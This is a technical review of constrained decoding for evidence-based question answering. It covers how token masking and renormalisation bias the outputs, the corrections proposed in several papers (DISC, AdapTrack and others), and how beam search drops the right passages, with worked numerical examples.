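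Other errors can be spotted because the path contains the wrong relation. For the question of who was president of Pakistan during the 1971 war, the path was "Indo-Pakistani War of 1971 » Prime Minister of Pakistan » Zulfikar Ali Bhutto". The reference answer was Yahya Khan, and the path shows that the search had gone to the office of prime minister instead. For the player with the most catches in the history of American professional football, the path was "2,000-yard club » Barry Sanders". That club is for running with the ball, not catching it, but a reader who does not know the sport may find the path convincing.

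Jain and colleagues find the paths "fairly meaningful and interpretable", and these examples support this for a reader who compares each keyword with the question. But a path of only names and dates gives the reader too little to compare. For example, Jain and colleagues list "Penny (United States coin) » zinc » Lincoln cent » 1943" as a correct answer to a question about when zinc was added to pennies, but a reader has to open the passage to know that it supports 1943.

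### What a passage score can miss

Jain and colleagues didn't check the evidence directly, and their passage score of 46.3 may not be a substitute. They computed it with scripts from Pyserini, a toolkit for search experiments, and don't define it themselves. If the scripts follow the usual definition, stated in *Phrase Retrieval Learns Passage Retrieval, Too* (2021), the score is the same string check used for SEAL's results. The answer "1931" with the Arden line about the ferry would then get full marks for both exact match and the passage.

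*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how large the gap can be. The researchers tested how well a search for the reference answer could reproduce the labels on 115 question-text pairs, which marked whether the text had enough information to answer the question. Of the texts that contained the reference answer, 13% did not have enough information, and the search missed about 24% of the texts that had enough. These pairs were hard by design, with much related but insufficient material, and the 13% can't simply be subtracted from 1-PAGER's score.

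An evaluation would come closer to what a user needs if people or a separate model judged the passages against the answer the system gave. Joren and colleagues call a text sufficient if some plausible answer follows from it, even if the system gave a different one. Searching a passage for the system's answer would be pointless, because the constraint already ensures it is there.

### Copying whole statements

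A sentence usually includes the relation between its terms, which a keyword path can omit. For example, "bridge at Arden » 1931" leaves the reader to guess what happened in 1931, whereas "The bridge at Arden opened in 1931" makes it clear. This is the main argument for requiring whole sentences as evidence, as RICHES does, although a copied sentence can still be irrelevant.

The copied statements can be shorter when the collection is a knowledge graph, which stores facts that link two things by a named relation, such as a film to a person by "director". In *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) build a trie of all the chains of one or two facts that start from something named in the question. A small model, fine-tuned for the task, writes ten chains that must come from the trie and follows each with a freely written candidate answer. A larger model then uses the chains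 and candidates to give the final answer.

On a set of complex questions, removing the constraint hardly changed the share the system answered correctly, but the share of correct answers whose chain existed in the graph fell from 100% to 48.1%. In one case without the constraint, the model wrote that the American football player JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa, then correctly answered that he came from Mobile, Alabama, so the answer can't have followed from the chain. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) concludes from this experiment that valid chains and accurate answers are different properties, and treats matching the intended question as a further requirement.

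The same experiments show that a valid chain can lead to a wrong answer. When Luo and colleagues removed the larger model and used the small model's candidates directly, precision on the complex questions was 32.8%. Some wrong answers were inevitable with ten candidates per question, but each came after a valid chain.

Even a correct answer with a valid chain can lack support. Asked for the wife of the historian Niall Ferguson, the constrained system found that he has a child, Thomas, and that Thomas has a parent named Ayaan Hirsi Ali. It correctly answered "Ayaan Hirsi Ali". Luo and colleagues present this as a success, but the chain doesn't establish that she is his wife, because two people can have a child without being married.

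### Switching between facts and free text

In *ReFactX*, Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a much larger database. They turned more than 800 million facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, into short texts such as "<Danny Boyle> <date of birth> <1956-10-20>" and stored them in a 95 GB prefix tree on disk. In a test with a small model, looking up the permitted tokens increased generation time by only 1.3%.

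The model controls when the constraint applies. It first writes a plan in its own words. When it writes the command "Fact:", the program switches the constraint on until the model has completed one fact from the tree, then switches it off. To find when the director of *Slumdog Millionaire* was born, the model retrieves the fact that names Danny Boyle as the director, then the fact with his date of birth, and then writes the answer without the constraint. Its instructions are to base the answer on the facts and to reply "I don't know" if it finds none that help.

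Pozzi and colleagues compared this with the same models given the same instructions but no constraint, so the models wrote the "facts" from memory. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B, which was also used to judge whether answers were correct. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions answered correctly, and precision is the percentage answered correctly among those for which the model gave an answer.

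| Question set | Precision, from memory | Precision, with ReFactX | Accuracy, from memory | Accuracy, with ReFactX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 61.4 | 93.6 | 56.5 | 81.0 |
| Mintaka | 83.7 | 91.8 | 82.0 | 56.0 |
| WebQSP | 82.1 | 85.2 | 80.5 | 63.5 |
| Bank | 23.1 | 50.0 | 18.3 | 42.8 |

Precision rose on all four sets. Accuracy fell on Mintaka and WebQSP, where the model already knew most of the answers. On Mintaka, the figures imply that the model answered 98% of the questions from memory but only 61% with ReFactX. It declined to answer the rest or reached the limit of 1,000 tokens. Small differences mean little because each public set is a sample of 200 questions, but the differences here are large.

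The Bank set is the best test of what valid facts alone can do, because the models are unlikely to have seen its data in training. Its 278 questions are about an anonymised company database from a European central bank. Every fact the model retrieved was in that database, but about half of its answers were still wrong. The other three models had precisions between 44.8% and 51.3%. The constraint applies to each fact separately and does not control which facts the model selects, whether it has enough of them or what it concludes.

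The models did worst on questions that ask for a count. The two largest answered fewer than 10% of those in the Bank set correctly, whereas their precision on ordinary yes-or-no questions was 77.8% and 85.2%. A count requires every relevant fact, and a list can be incomplete even if every fact in it is genuine. A model asked how many films Danny Boyle has directed could retrieve eight real ones, miss the rest, and answer "eight".

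The decoder writes from left to right, so a fact has to begin with something the model already has. A fact that starts with a film can lead to its director, but the director's name can't lead back to the film unless the tree also stores the fact in reverse. Pozzi and colleagues added reversed facts for the Bank set. For counting, they suggest letting the model explore with ReFactX and then passing the results to a database query tool.

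A valid fact can also be false. El Hamdani's team chose YAGO over Wikidata after finding errors in Wikidata, such as "independent politician" listed as a political party. YAGO's consistency rules remove about 28% of Wikidata's facts, though a fact that breaks a rule isn't always false. ReFactX uses Wikidata directly, and its constraint ensures only that a statement is in the database.

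## Why blocking tokens gives high scores to text the model thought unlikely

A constrained decoder can only write text that is in the collection, so the quality of its output depends on which permitted text it ranks first. It can rank the wrong text first in two ways. In a search error, the decoder drops the right text before completing it, even though that text would have scored highest. In a score error, the decoder completes both texts and the wrong one scores higher. A wider beam can fix a search error but not a score error, because the right text would still score lower than the wrong one.

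Renormalisation, which rescales the permitted tokens' probabilities to sum to one, is a common source of score errors. It does no harm within a single step, because the permitted tokens keep their order. But the scaling factor depends on the prefix, so two outputs that diverge early have their scores multiplied by different amounts. The output that had to continue with the least likely tokens gets the largest increase.

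### The wanted distribution and the masked one

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model, writing freely, gives to a complete output $x$, and let $S$ be the set of permitted outputs. The wanted distribution removes everything outside $S$ and leaves the proportions inside it alone:

$$p(x \mid S) = \frac{p(x)}{\sum_{x' \in S} p(x')} \quad \text{for } x \in S$$

If the model considers one permitted sentence twice as likely as another, it should remain twice as likely under the constraint.

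Masking, which blocks tokens step by step, doesn't preserve the model's relative probabilities for valid strings if the program also renormalises. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows this with three-bit strings. The model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step, and the constraint requires exactly one 1. Only 001, 010 and 100 are valid. The model gives each of them 1/8, so each should get 1/3 under the constraint.

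| Output | Wanted | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Masked and renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 010 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 100 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

At the first step, both bits can begin a valid string, so the program blocks nothing and each bit keeps its probability of 1/2. The two valid strings that begin with 0 share a total probability of 1/2, while the only one that begins with 1 has a probability of 1/2. To reach the wanted distribution, the program would have to give 0 a probability of 2/3 at the first step, even though the constraint blocks nothing there.

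### Washington instead of Paris

The same effect can rank a wrong sentence first in a document search. Li and colleagues give an example in the RetroLLM appendix. The question asks for the capital of France, and the collection holds "The capital city of France is Paris" and "The capital of America is Washington D.C." No sentence in the collection begins "The capital of France". Their example has no probabilities, so the ones below are invented, with the rest of each sentence treated as a single step.

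| | The capital **of** America is Washington D.C. | The capital **city** of France is Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Next word after "The capital" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Rest of the sentence | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| Raw score | 0.0009 | 0.09 |
| Wanted probability | 1% | 99% |
| Rest of the sentence, renormalised | 1 | 1 |
| Renormalised score | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The model gives "of" a probability of 0.9 because "The capital of France" is the usual wording. The collection doesn't contain that wording, and the only word permitted after "The capital of" is "America", to which the model gives a probability of 0.001. Renormalisation raises this to 1, so the sentence about America keeps the full 0.9 that the model gave "of" because "France" was likely to follow.

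The winner depends on both the scores and the beam size:

| Beam size | Raw scores | Renormalised scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Washington | Washington |
| 2 | Paris | Washington |

With a beam of one, the decoder keeps "of" and drops "city", so it discards the sentence about Paris before scoring all of it. Li and colleagues call this false pruning. With a beam of two and raw scores, the decoder keeps both sentences and Paris wins by 100 to 1. With renormalised scores, Washington wins by 9 to 1, and no beam size changes the result.

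A model computes a number called a logit for each token, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If a program blocks tokens before the softmax, it renormalises, because the permitted tokens then share all the probability, whereas blocking tokens afterwards leaves the permitted ones with the probabilities the model gave them. RetroLLM blocks tokens before the softmax when it generates evidence.

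1-PAGER uses the unscaled values in all its experiments. Jain and colleagues compared them with renormalised values on the question "where did the butchers in the slaughterhouse cases live". With renormalisation, the system wrote the path "Slaughterhouse Five » but" and stopped. The first keyword had led to the wrong documents, and Jain and colleagues suspect that "but" was the start of "butcher", a word none of those documents contained. The search should then have switched to another candidate, but so few continuations remained that renormalisation inflated the probability of every one, including the end-of-output marker. With unscaled values, the path became "Slaughterhouse cases » Butcher".

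This is one question, and Jain and colleagues don't report the effect on overall accuracy. The second path reaches the right subject but still fails, because its answer, "Butcher", isn't a place.

Unscaled scores are enough for beam search, which only has to rank its candidates. A program that draws tokens at random has to renormalise first, so that the probabilities of the permitted tokens sum to one. Most research on corrections therefore concerns sampling.

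### Allowed probability

The program already computes a number that exposes these steps. The allowed probability at a prefix $h$ is the share of the model's next-token probability that falls on permitted tokens. If $A(h)$ is the set of permitted tokens,

$$\alpha(h) = \sum_{a \in A(h)} p(a \mid h)$$

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call this the feasible mass. Renormalisation divides by it at every step, so the renormalised score of a complete output is

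$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_n}$$

A log of the sentence about America would show an allowed probability of 1 after "The capital" and 0.001 after "The capital of". The final renormalised score of 0.9 doesn't reflect the 0.001. The raw score of 0.0009 does, but ordinary uncertainty can produce a similar score. For example, a quotation of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7 and none of them forced, has a raw score of about 0.0008.

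The lowest value in the log is more informative than the average. The sentence about America has seven words. If each word is one token and every step except the lowest had an allowed probability of 1, the geometric mean would be 0.37, which looks unremarkable.

A low allowed probability marks a place where the constraint, and not the model, determined the text, but the decoder hasn't necessarily gone wrong there. Suppose it has copied "The bridge at Arden opened in" and the only permitted next token is "1931". A model that has never seen anything about this bridge might give that year a probability of 0.01, even though it is the fact the user wanted. Someone still has to read the passage to find out whether the result is a new fact or an irrelevant one.

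**Adding up the distortion.** Reddy and colleagues measure the total effect of masking with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. A single masked step has a divergence of $\log(1/\alpha)$ from the model's own distribution, and over a whole output the steps add up:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \frac{1}{\alpha_t}\right]$$

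The right-hand side is the sum's average over the outputs that masking produces. For the two sentences about capitals, it is $0.9 \log(1/0.001) + 0.1 \log(1/0.9)$, or 6.23 with natural logarithms.

Only part of that figure is bias. The model gave the two permitted sentences a total probability of 0.0909, so any method that writes only those sentences must diverge from the unconstrained model by at least $\log(1/0.0909)$, or 2.40. The remaining 3.83 is how far the masked distribution diverges from the desired one.

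The bias depends on how unevenly the allowed probabilities fall. As Li, Li and Li (2025), in *AdapTrack*, show, masking changes the ratio between two outputs $x$ and $x'$ to

$$\frac{q(x)}{q(x')} = \frac{p(x)}{p(x')} \cdot \frac{\alpha'_1 \cdots \alpha'_m}{\alpha_1 \cdots \alpha_n}$$

For Washington against Paris, the raw ratio is 1 to 100 and the second factor is 0.9/0.001, or 900, so the ratio after masking is 9 to 1. If both sentences had the same product of allowed probabilities, the second factor would be 1 and masking would not change the ratio, however small the product was.

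Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, prove that the bias can grow without limit as the model puts less of its probability on permitted outputs. They describe this as universal, but the theorem describes a worst case. For any total probability on permitted outputs, some model and set of permitted outputs have a bias of this size, but other sets with the same total can have none.

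### Estimating whether the rest of the text will be permitted

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exact correction is to multiply the probability of each permitted token by the chance that the model, writing freely from there, would finish with a permitted output. In the example about capitals, that chance is 0.001 after "of" and 0.9 after "city". The products, 0.0009 and 0.09, are the raw scores. Scaling them to sum to one gives the desired 1% and 99%.

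Calculating this chance exactly is infeasible for long outputs, and the published corrections differ mainly in how they get around the problem.

Ye and colleagues' method, DISC, draws a complete output with ordinary masking and multiplies together the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step. It accepts the output with a probability equal to this product, and otherwise draws again. Multiplying by the product cancels the division in the renormalised score, so accepted outputs appear in proportion to the model's original probabilities. The sentence about Washington would come up in 90% of draws but be accepted only one time in 1,000. The sentence about Paris would come up in 10% of draws and be accepted nine times in ten. Getting an accepted sentence would take 11 draws on average, and 99% of accepted sentences would be the one about Paris.

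To limit computation, DISC stops after a fixed number of rejected draws, makes the same number of new draws, and chooses one of these with probability proportional to its product. With a limit of four, Paris would be chosen about 55% of the time, up from 10% with masking alone.

Ye and colleagues tested DISC on tasks close to document search, in which a model writes the title of the right Wikipedia page. For document retrieval, they used a small fine-tuned model, 11 sets of queries and about 5.9 million titles. The average retrieval score was 0.588 without a constraint, 0.616 with an ordinary trie and 0.640 with DISC and a limit of four. They also tested Llama 3.2 3B with three worked examples and no further training. Replacing the trie with DISC raised its relevance score from 0.600 to 0.735 for finding pages about a query, and from 0.271 to 0.295 for finding pages that bear on climate claims.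 The correction doesn't explain all of the larger gain, because DISC already scored 0.640 on that task with a limit of one, where it should have performed like the trie.

Another of their results matters more to anyone who already uses beam search. The task was to name the page that a phrase in an article refers to, and scores were averaged over six datasets. With a beam of one, raising the limit from one draw to four improved the score from 0.776 to 0.789. Keeping the limit at one and widening the beam to two instead improved it to 0.807. With the wider beam, allowing a second draw added only 0.002.

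AdapTrack lets the decoder revise tokens it has already written. In its main example, a code model had to complete a call to a matrix-rank function in PyTorch 2.0. The model's most likely completion, `matrix_rank`, had a probability of 57.44% but no longer exists in that version. The second most likely, `linalg.matrix_rank`, had 19.21% and was valid. Masking instead made `matrix_power`, an unrelated function, the most likely result, raising its probability from 0.20% to 57.70%. This happened because the prefix "matrix_" was still allowed, since other valid functions begin that way, but masking then blocked "rank", which held 99.59% of the model's probability for what came next.

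When AdapTrack reaches such a point, it recalculates the probabilities of the earlier tokens. Here the probability of starting with "matrix" falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. AdapTrack keeps "matrix" with a probability of 0.55/60.46, about 0.9%, and otherwise goes back and chooses another token. Li, Li and Li prove that the outputs explored during decoding then keep the relative probabilities the model assigned them.

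One test of AdapTrack on computer code used 419 TensorFlow functions that need a longer prefix in version 2, so the shorter name that a model tends to write is no longer valid. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B completed 10.98% of the version 2 names correctly with masking and 50.60% with AdapTrack. On 1,000 real GitHub files that use these functions, StarCoder2 7B's accuracy rose from 29.80% with masking to 41.40% with AdapTrack. On two sets of general programming problems, where the constraints conflict less often with what a model tends to write, the largest gain in first-attempt accuracy was about five percentage points. A document collection probably resembles the TensorFlow test more closely, since its wording often differs from what a model would write.

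Dang and colleagues keep several partial outputs at once, as beam search does, but drop and duplicate them at random, with weights that compensate for the bias. The more partial outputs the program keeps, the closer the results come to the intended distribution. To reduce the number needed, they train a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model. The hidden Markov model is simple enough that the program can calculate, for any prefix, how likely the model's continuation is to satisfy the constraint.

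They tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on function calls and database queries, and with an older model on sentences that had to include given keywords. For function calls in JSON with 16 partial outputs, accuracy was 69.7% when starting from masking and 71.6% when starting from the hidden Markov model. For database queries, the same change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 67.9% with four partial outputs, but lowered it from 59.8% to 56.2% with one, since a single output has no others to be ranked against. Generation with the hidden Markov model took 3 to 10 times as long as without a constraint, depending on the model's size, while masking alone added 8% to the time.

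The method needs the constraint expressed as a finite automaton, a network of states linked by permitted tokens, and the computation required grows with the square of the number of links. The automaton for database queries had about 32,000 states. An automaton for all the text in SEAL's 21 million passages would be far larger, so the method is unlikely to work there in its present form.

Özgü and colleagues use the parser that enforces a grammar to predict whether the model's finished output will be valid. The parser tracks which rule the text is in the middle of, and this is a good clue. For each grammar, they collect 1,000 unconstrained outputs, label each one as valid or invalid, and train a very small model to predict the label from the parser's state and the next token. On formulas about bit strings and on database queries, divergence from the target distribution was four to five times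 lower than with masking, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. The divergence figures measure closeness to the model's own distribution, not whether the answers were correct.

Such a predictor would be hard to train for a document collection. A model writing freely would almost never reproduce a long passage word for word, so nearly all the labels would be "invalid". Ordinary prose also has no compact set of rules whose state could summarise a prefix.

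### Drafting before constraining

Reddy and colleagues instead change the model's input. The model first writes an unconstrained draft, and the program then adds the draft to the input and applies the constraint to a second output. If the draft makes the permitted tokens more likely, renormalisation raises their probabilities less. The program can also generate several drafts and keep the output with the highest product of allowed probabilities.

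Reddy and colleagues tested the method on three sets of mathematics problems and one of formal logic, with outputs in JSON or a formal grammar. Average accuracy across six models and these four sets rose from 32.9% to 43.5%. On school mathematics, a 1-billion-parameter model rose from 15.24% to 39.04%. To check that masking caused the low scores, they measured its effect separately from that of the instruction to use JSON. On harder mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.4% with a plain prompt, 71.2% when the prompt also described the format, and 43.6% when masking enforced the format.

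They attribute the drop to renormalisation at steps with a low allowed probability, but one of their examples suggests a different cause. The model had to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 and output a JSON object containing only the final answer. With masking, it answered 27. With a draft, it gave the correct answer, 14. Every valid output begins with the same brackets, quotation marks and field name, so the allowed probabilities at those steps are the same for both answers and cancel out of the ratio. Renormalisation there can't have favoured 27 over 14. However, 27 is the value of 2*x* − 1, an intermediate step in the solution. The draft gave the model room for working that the JSON format did not.

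Drafting may therefore help most when an answer takes several steps of reasoning. It has a weakness when the task is to copy from a collection, because the draft uses the model's wording. A draft that reads "The capital of France is Paris" contains the right answer, but it could also make "of" even more likely after "The capital" and lead the decoder towards the sentence about America. Reddy and colleagues didn't test the method on document collections.

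### Why an exact correction doesn't give support

All the corrections except drafting are meant to produce the wanted distribution, which contains only the model's probabilities for permitted text. If the model gives an unhelpful sentence a higher probability than a helpful one, even a perfect correction will preserve that order.

An exact correction can even make the answer worse. Suppose the Arden collection gains a fifth line, "The bridge at Arden opened to traffic", and the model is asked again when the bridge opened. After "opened", it gives "in" a probability of 0.5 and then "1931" only 0.01, because it hasn't learned the year. It gives "to" 0.1 and then "traffic" 0.5. The raw scores after "opened" are therefore 0.005 for the line with the year and 0.05 for the vague one. An exact correction gives the line with the year 9%, while renormalised masking gives it 83% because it ignores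 the low probability of "1931". The bias helps here because the improbable token happens to be the one that answers the question.

A correction also can't bring back text that the constraint has blocked. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues studied a type checker for the programming language TypeScript that rejects some valid programs because it doesn't support every feature of the language. At the lowest temperature, which makes sampling least random, Qwen 2.5 32B solved 82.3% of one set of problems without the checker and 72.3% with it. The checker often pushed the model into writing unlikely code that continued until it reached the time or length limit. In a separate experiment, a complete set of syntax rules raised the share of correct programs by up to 54% in relative terms, whereas incomplete rules cut it by up to 97%. Fine-tuning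 the models on code that the type checker accepts removed more than half of the time-outs.

Every document collection is incomplete in this sense, because the search blocks accurate restatements of the collection's own lines. The collection can also lack the answer altogether. If the sentence about Paris were missing, the sentence about Washington would be the only permitted output. Its wanted probability would be 100%, so even an exact correction would return it every time. The allowed probability logged at the word "America" would still be 0.001.

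## How beam search loses the right passage and answers from a wrong one

In false pruning, the search error that turned Paris into Washington in the earlier example, the opening of the right passage falls out of the beam and no later step can bring it back. In a large collection, this leads to a wrong answer as follows:

1. Almost any short opening occurs somewhere in the collection, so the constraint blocks very little at first.
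2. The decoder ranks the openings by probability, and the right passage may start with words the model did not expect.
3. The beam keeps a few plausible openings and drops the right one.
4. As the text gets longer, it matches fewer places in the collection. Once only one place is left, the index permits a single token at each step, and the decoder copies that document whatever it is about.
5. The constraint switches off when the evidence ends, and the model writes an answer after the copied text.

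Nothing in this process raises an error. The evidence is in the collection, the beam is full and the answer is fluent. If the program renormalises probabilities over the allowed tokens, the forced steps don't lower the score.

Li and colleagues take the term "false pruning" from *Generative Retrieval via Term Set Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which illustrates it with the query "what is the sodium level in white bread". Each document has an artificial question as its identifier, which the model must reproduce to retrieve the document. The right document's identifier begins "what is the calorie", and the identifier of a document about egg white begins "what is the sodium". The two first differ at the fourth word, where the model gives "sodium" the higher probability, presumably because the word is in the query, and the decoder drops the right document.

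### Five beams for one question

Li and colleagues designed RetroLLM to avoid such losses and compared it with a plain constrained search. The plain search copied evidence from an index of Wikipedia, and the model then answered without a constraint. Each run returned five pieces of evidence in order of probability, each followed by its own answer. The first of these answers counted as the system's answer.

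Li and colleagues put each of the five outputs in its own group and set a diversity penalty of 1.0, so the outputs did not compete as they would in an ordinary beam of five. In the usual implementation of these settings, each group runs a separate search, which lowers a token's score if an earlier group chose it at the same step. With one output per group, each search is greedy apart from the penalty, so it keeps only one candidate opening. Li and colleagues report that without these settings the five outputs would be very similar and the evidence much less accurate.

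They print all five outputs for the question "who got the first nobel prize in physics?", whose answer is Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen:

| Beam | Opening | Where the text led | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "in 1901, the first" | The first season of baseball's American League, then a batting record | Roger Maris |
| 2 | "the first physics" | A laboratory in a Danish school | 1903 |
| 3 | "william johnson Jonathan Elliot" | The start of a historian's biography, cut off in mid-sentence | Jonathan Elliot |
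| 4 | "the first physics Nobel prize winner" | The first such winner born in an Arab country | Cohen-Tannoudji |
| 5 | "the first prize was awarded in" | The year 2004, then a man's childhood in the Shaw family | "He was the sixth of the seven children in the Shaw family" |

Four of the openings are sensible. The first Nobel prizes date from 1901, so "in 1901, the first" could have led to the right fact. But the next words in the collection were "year of play", and from there the decoder was copying an article about baseball. Beam 5 went wrong at the date, since "the first prize was awarded in" fits both the Nobel prize and the Shaw Prize, a much newer science award.

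Beams 2 and 4 share the words "the first physics". One continues with "Nobel prize winner" and the other with "and chemistry laboratory", and the diversity penalty may have helped separate them. Beam 4 comes closest, with a Nobel laureate in physics, but "first" applies to his place of birth.

Beam 3 starts with irrelevant text. It appears to run from the end of one text into the title of another, and the historian's dates appear in it as "178420131846". The 2013 in the middle is the character code for the dash in "1784–1846", so the evidence includes an error made in preparing the collection.

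The right sentence was available, since the full RetroLLM system copied it for the same question. It begins "The first Nobel Prize in Physics was awarded to". All five plain beams start with a lower-case letter, as the question does. "The" and "the" are different tokens, so a beam that started with "the first" could no longer reach the beginning of that sentence.

Li and colleagues state that all the printed evidence comes from Wikipedia, but some of it may not be an exact copy. Beam 1 has "roger maris" in lower case and gives him a batting average of .197 in 1962, when he hit .256. Beam 4 describes the Mainau Declaration of 2015, a statement on climate change, as a call for a boycott. Either Wikipedia contained these errors at the time or the constraint failed. An engineer can check which by looking up the string in the index.

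The model took its answer from the evidence in these five outputs, but it doesn't always. Li and colleagues also print the outputs for "Who was the man behind The Chipmunks?", for which the reference answer is David Seville. One beam started with "alvin", the name of the best-known chipmunk, and continued it to "alvinophilia", a word from the collection that means an attraction to navels. The model answered "Alvin". Another beam copied a passage about chipmunks as prey, and the model again answered "Alvin", which doesn't appear in the passage.

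The text copied in a third beam was about how the makers of some cartoons produced the chipmunks' voices. The model answered "Ross Bagdasarian", which is David Seville's real name. The answer is correct, but the copied text doesn't mention him, so the name must have come from the model's training. A reader who assumed that the quotation supports the answer because the answer is correct would be mistaken.

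### How quickly the evidence drifts

To find out when the decoder's evidence goes wrong, Li and colleagues used a separate ranking model to rate how relevant the text so far was to the question after each token. They compared these ratings with those for known good evidence cut off at the same lengths.

Relevance fell sharply when the index covered the whole collection, most steeply within the first 13 tokens. It fell much less when the index held only relevant documents, and the decoder then found the right evidence more often across the beam sizes tested.

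This experiment supports their explanation that a large collection offers too many openings, and that the decoder cannot predict from an opening what will follow. The same model could often pick good evidence when unrelated documents were excluded. But building the restricted index required knowing which documents were relevant, which is what a search is supposed to find out. The restriction also limited how far the text could drift off topic, since even a badly chosen sentence would come from a document on the right subject.

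The early tokens matter most because the decoder has more tokens to choose from at that stage. Li and colleagues left the middle 80% of each piece of evidence out of RetroLLM's training signal because the index permits few alternatives there.

This severely harmed retrieval. The next table compares the plain constrained search with E5, a dense retriever, which finds passages by comparing numerical representations of the question and the text. The figures are recall, the percentage of questions for which the first result, or any of the first five, counted as correct.

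| Question set | Constrained search, first result | E5, first result | Constrained search, first five | E5, first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 13.1 | 55.7 | 26.9 | 77.3 |
| TriviaQA | 23.0 | 61.6 | 46.9 | 77.8 |
| PopQA | 10.9 | 51.7 | 21.2 | 70.9 |
| HotpotQA | 11.8 | 32.3 | 21.6 | 52.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 9.4 | 21.6 | 19.0 | 39.8 |

For the first three sets, whose questions need only one fact, Li and colleagues report average recall at rank one of 15.7% for the constrained search, 37.8% for ordinary keyword search and 54.3% for E5. (The three E5 figures average 56.3%, so 54.3% may be a slip.) Any of the five constrained outputs was correct for only 31.7% of these questions, so choosing better among the finished beams could not have closed the gap.

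The length of the results may explain part of the gap of about 40 points, but hardly all of it. If the scoring used the usual check for the answer string, a whole passage would be more likely to pass than a sentence or two. The plain search also gave less accurate answers than the model did with no constraint.

### Dropped early or outscored at the end

Low recall can come from search errors or score errors. To tell them apart, an engineer can have the model score the whole right passage and compare that score with the score of the passage the search ranked first.

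*Planning Ahead in Generative Retrieval* (Zeng, Luo and Zamani, 2024) compared beam search with scoring every passage in MS MARCO, a set of search-engine queries with 8.8 million passages. The model, RIPOR, retrieves a passage by writing a short code. Scoring every passage gave better results than beam search, even with a beam size of 1,000. The model had therefore scored some relevant passages highly enough to be retrieved, but beam search had dropped them.

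The problem persists in newer work. In *Lost in Decoding?*, Mekonnen, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran a system that Zeng and colleagues built to keep beam search from pruning promising openings. The system adds an estimate of how relevant the documents behind each opening are. Without that estimate, recall in the first ten results fell from 67.1% to 61.3%. Pruning may not explain the whole drop, because the estimate may also improve the final ranking.

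Yao and Zhu (2026), in *Where Beam Search Loses Top-Ranked Items*, traced the step at which each loss happens, but in product recommendation rather than document search. Their model identifies each product by four codes, and the catalogues, with 12,000 to 18,000 products, are small enough to score in full. They compared the ten products with the highest full scores to the ten that beam search returned. In all six combinations of catalogue and coding method, every top-ten product that beam search missed had dropped out at the first code.

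Widening the beam at that step alone recovered most of them. In one test, a beam of 50 at every step found 88.4% of the model's true top ten. A beam of 100 at the first step, narrowing to 30, 20 and 10, found 99.3% with the same nominal amount of search. Moving the width of 100 to the second or third step found only 74.9%, because a later step cannot recover a branch that an earlier one has dropped.

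But the better search barely improved the recommendations. Among 35,598 users, the number whose actual next item appeared in the top ten rose from 659 to 677. The search now reproduced the model's ranking almost perfectly, but the model usually ranked the actual next item below the top ten.

The result may also apply only partly to text. The first code of a product stands for a group of related items, whereas the first word of a sentence groups unrelated documents. A decoder copying text may therefore have to keep many candidates for several tokens rather than just one, and the drift over 13 tokens in RetroLLM's study is consistent with this.

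*WIDE* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one reason why a right result can score low even when the search doesn't drop it. The task is finding images from a written query, again by generating codes. The codes also describe details that the query leaves open, such as the light or the colour of the sand when the query is "a dog on a beach", and the decoder has to choose a value for each. If it has $n$ equally likely choices, the right image's probability is divided by $n$ at that step, although nothing about the image conflicts with the query. An irrelevant image with more typical details loses less probability and can rank above it. The paper calls this "forced hallucination".

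Sentences have the same weakness. The question about the Nobel prize doesn't help a model predict that the sentence about Röntgen continues "in recognition of the extraordinary services he rendered". Each unexpected word lowers the sentence's score, and a sentence about something else with more predictable wording loses less.

### Why a perfect judge of relevance would still fail

Better training alone may not prevent the errors seen in the experiments so far, which used imperfect models. *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that even an ideal model, which knows exactly how relevant every possible document is to a query, can go wrong when it has to search a particular collection token by token. The paper separately analyses the error caused by the constraint and the error caused by beam search.

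Suppose every sequence of $m$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k$ tokens is a possible document, and the collection contains each one with probability $p$, whatever the query. The ideal model chooses the first token by the total relevance of all possible documents that begin with it. It should count only the documents in the collection, but at this step the constraint only identifies which first tokens are valid. For example, "The capital of" seemed a good opening for the question about France, but no sentence in the collection continued it with "France".

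Let $d_1$ be the first token, $C$ the condition that the whole document is in the collection, $C_1$ the condition that its first token is permitted, and $C_{>1}$ the condition that the rest is. The error at the first step is the divergence between the correct distribution and the one the model uses:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[P(\cdot \mid C) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid C_1)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{d_1 \sim P(\cdot \mid C)}\big[\log P(C_{>1} \mid d_1)\big] - \log P(C_{>1} \mid C_1)$$

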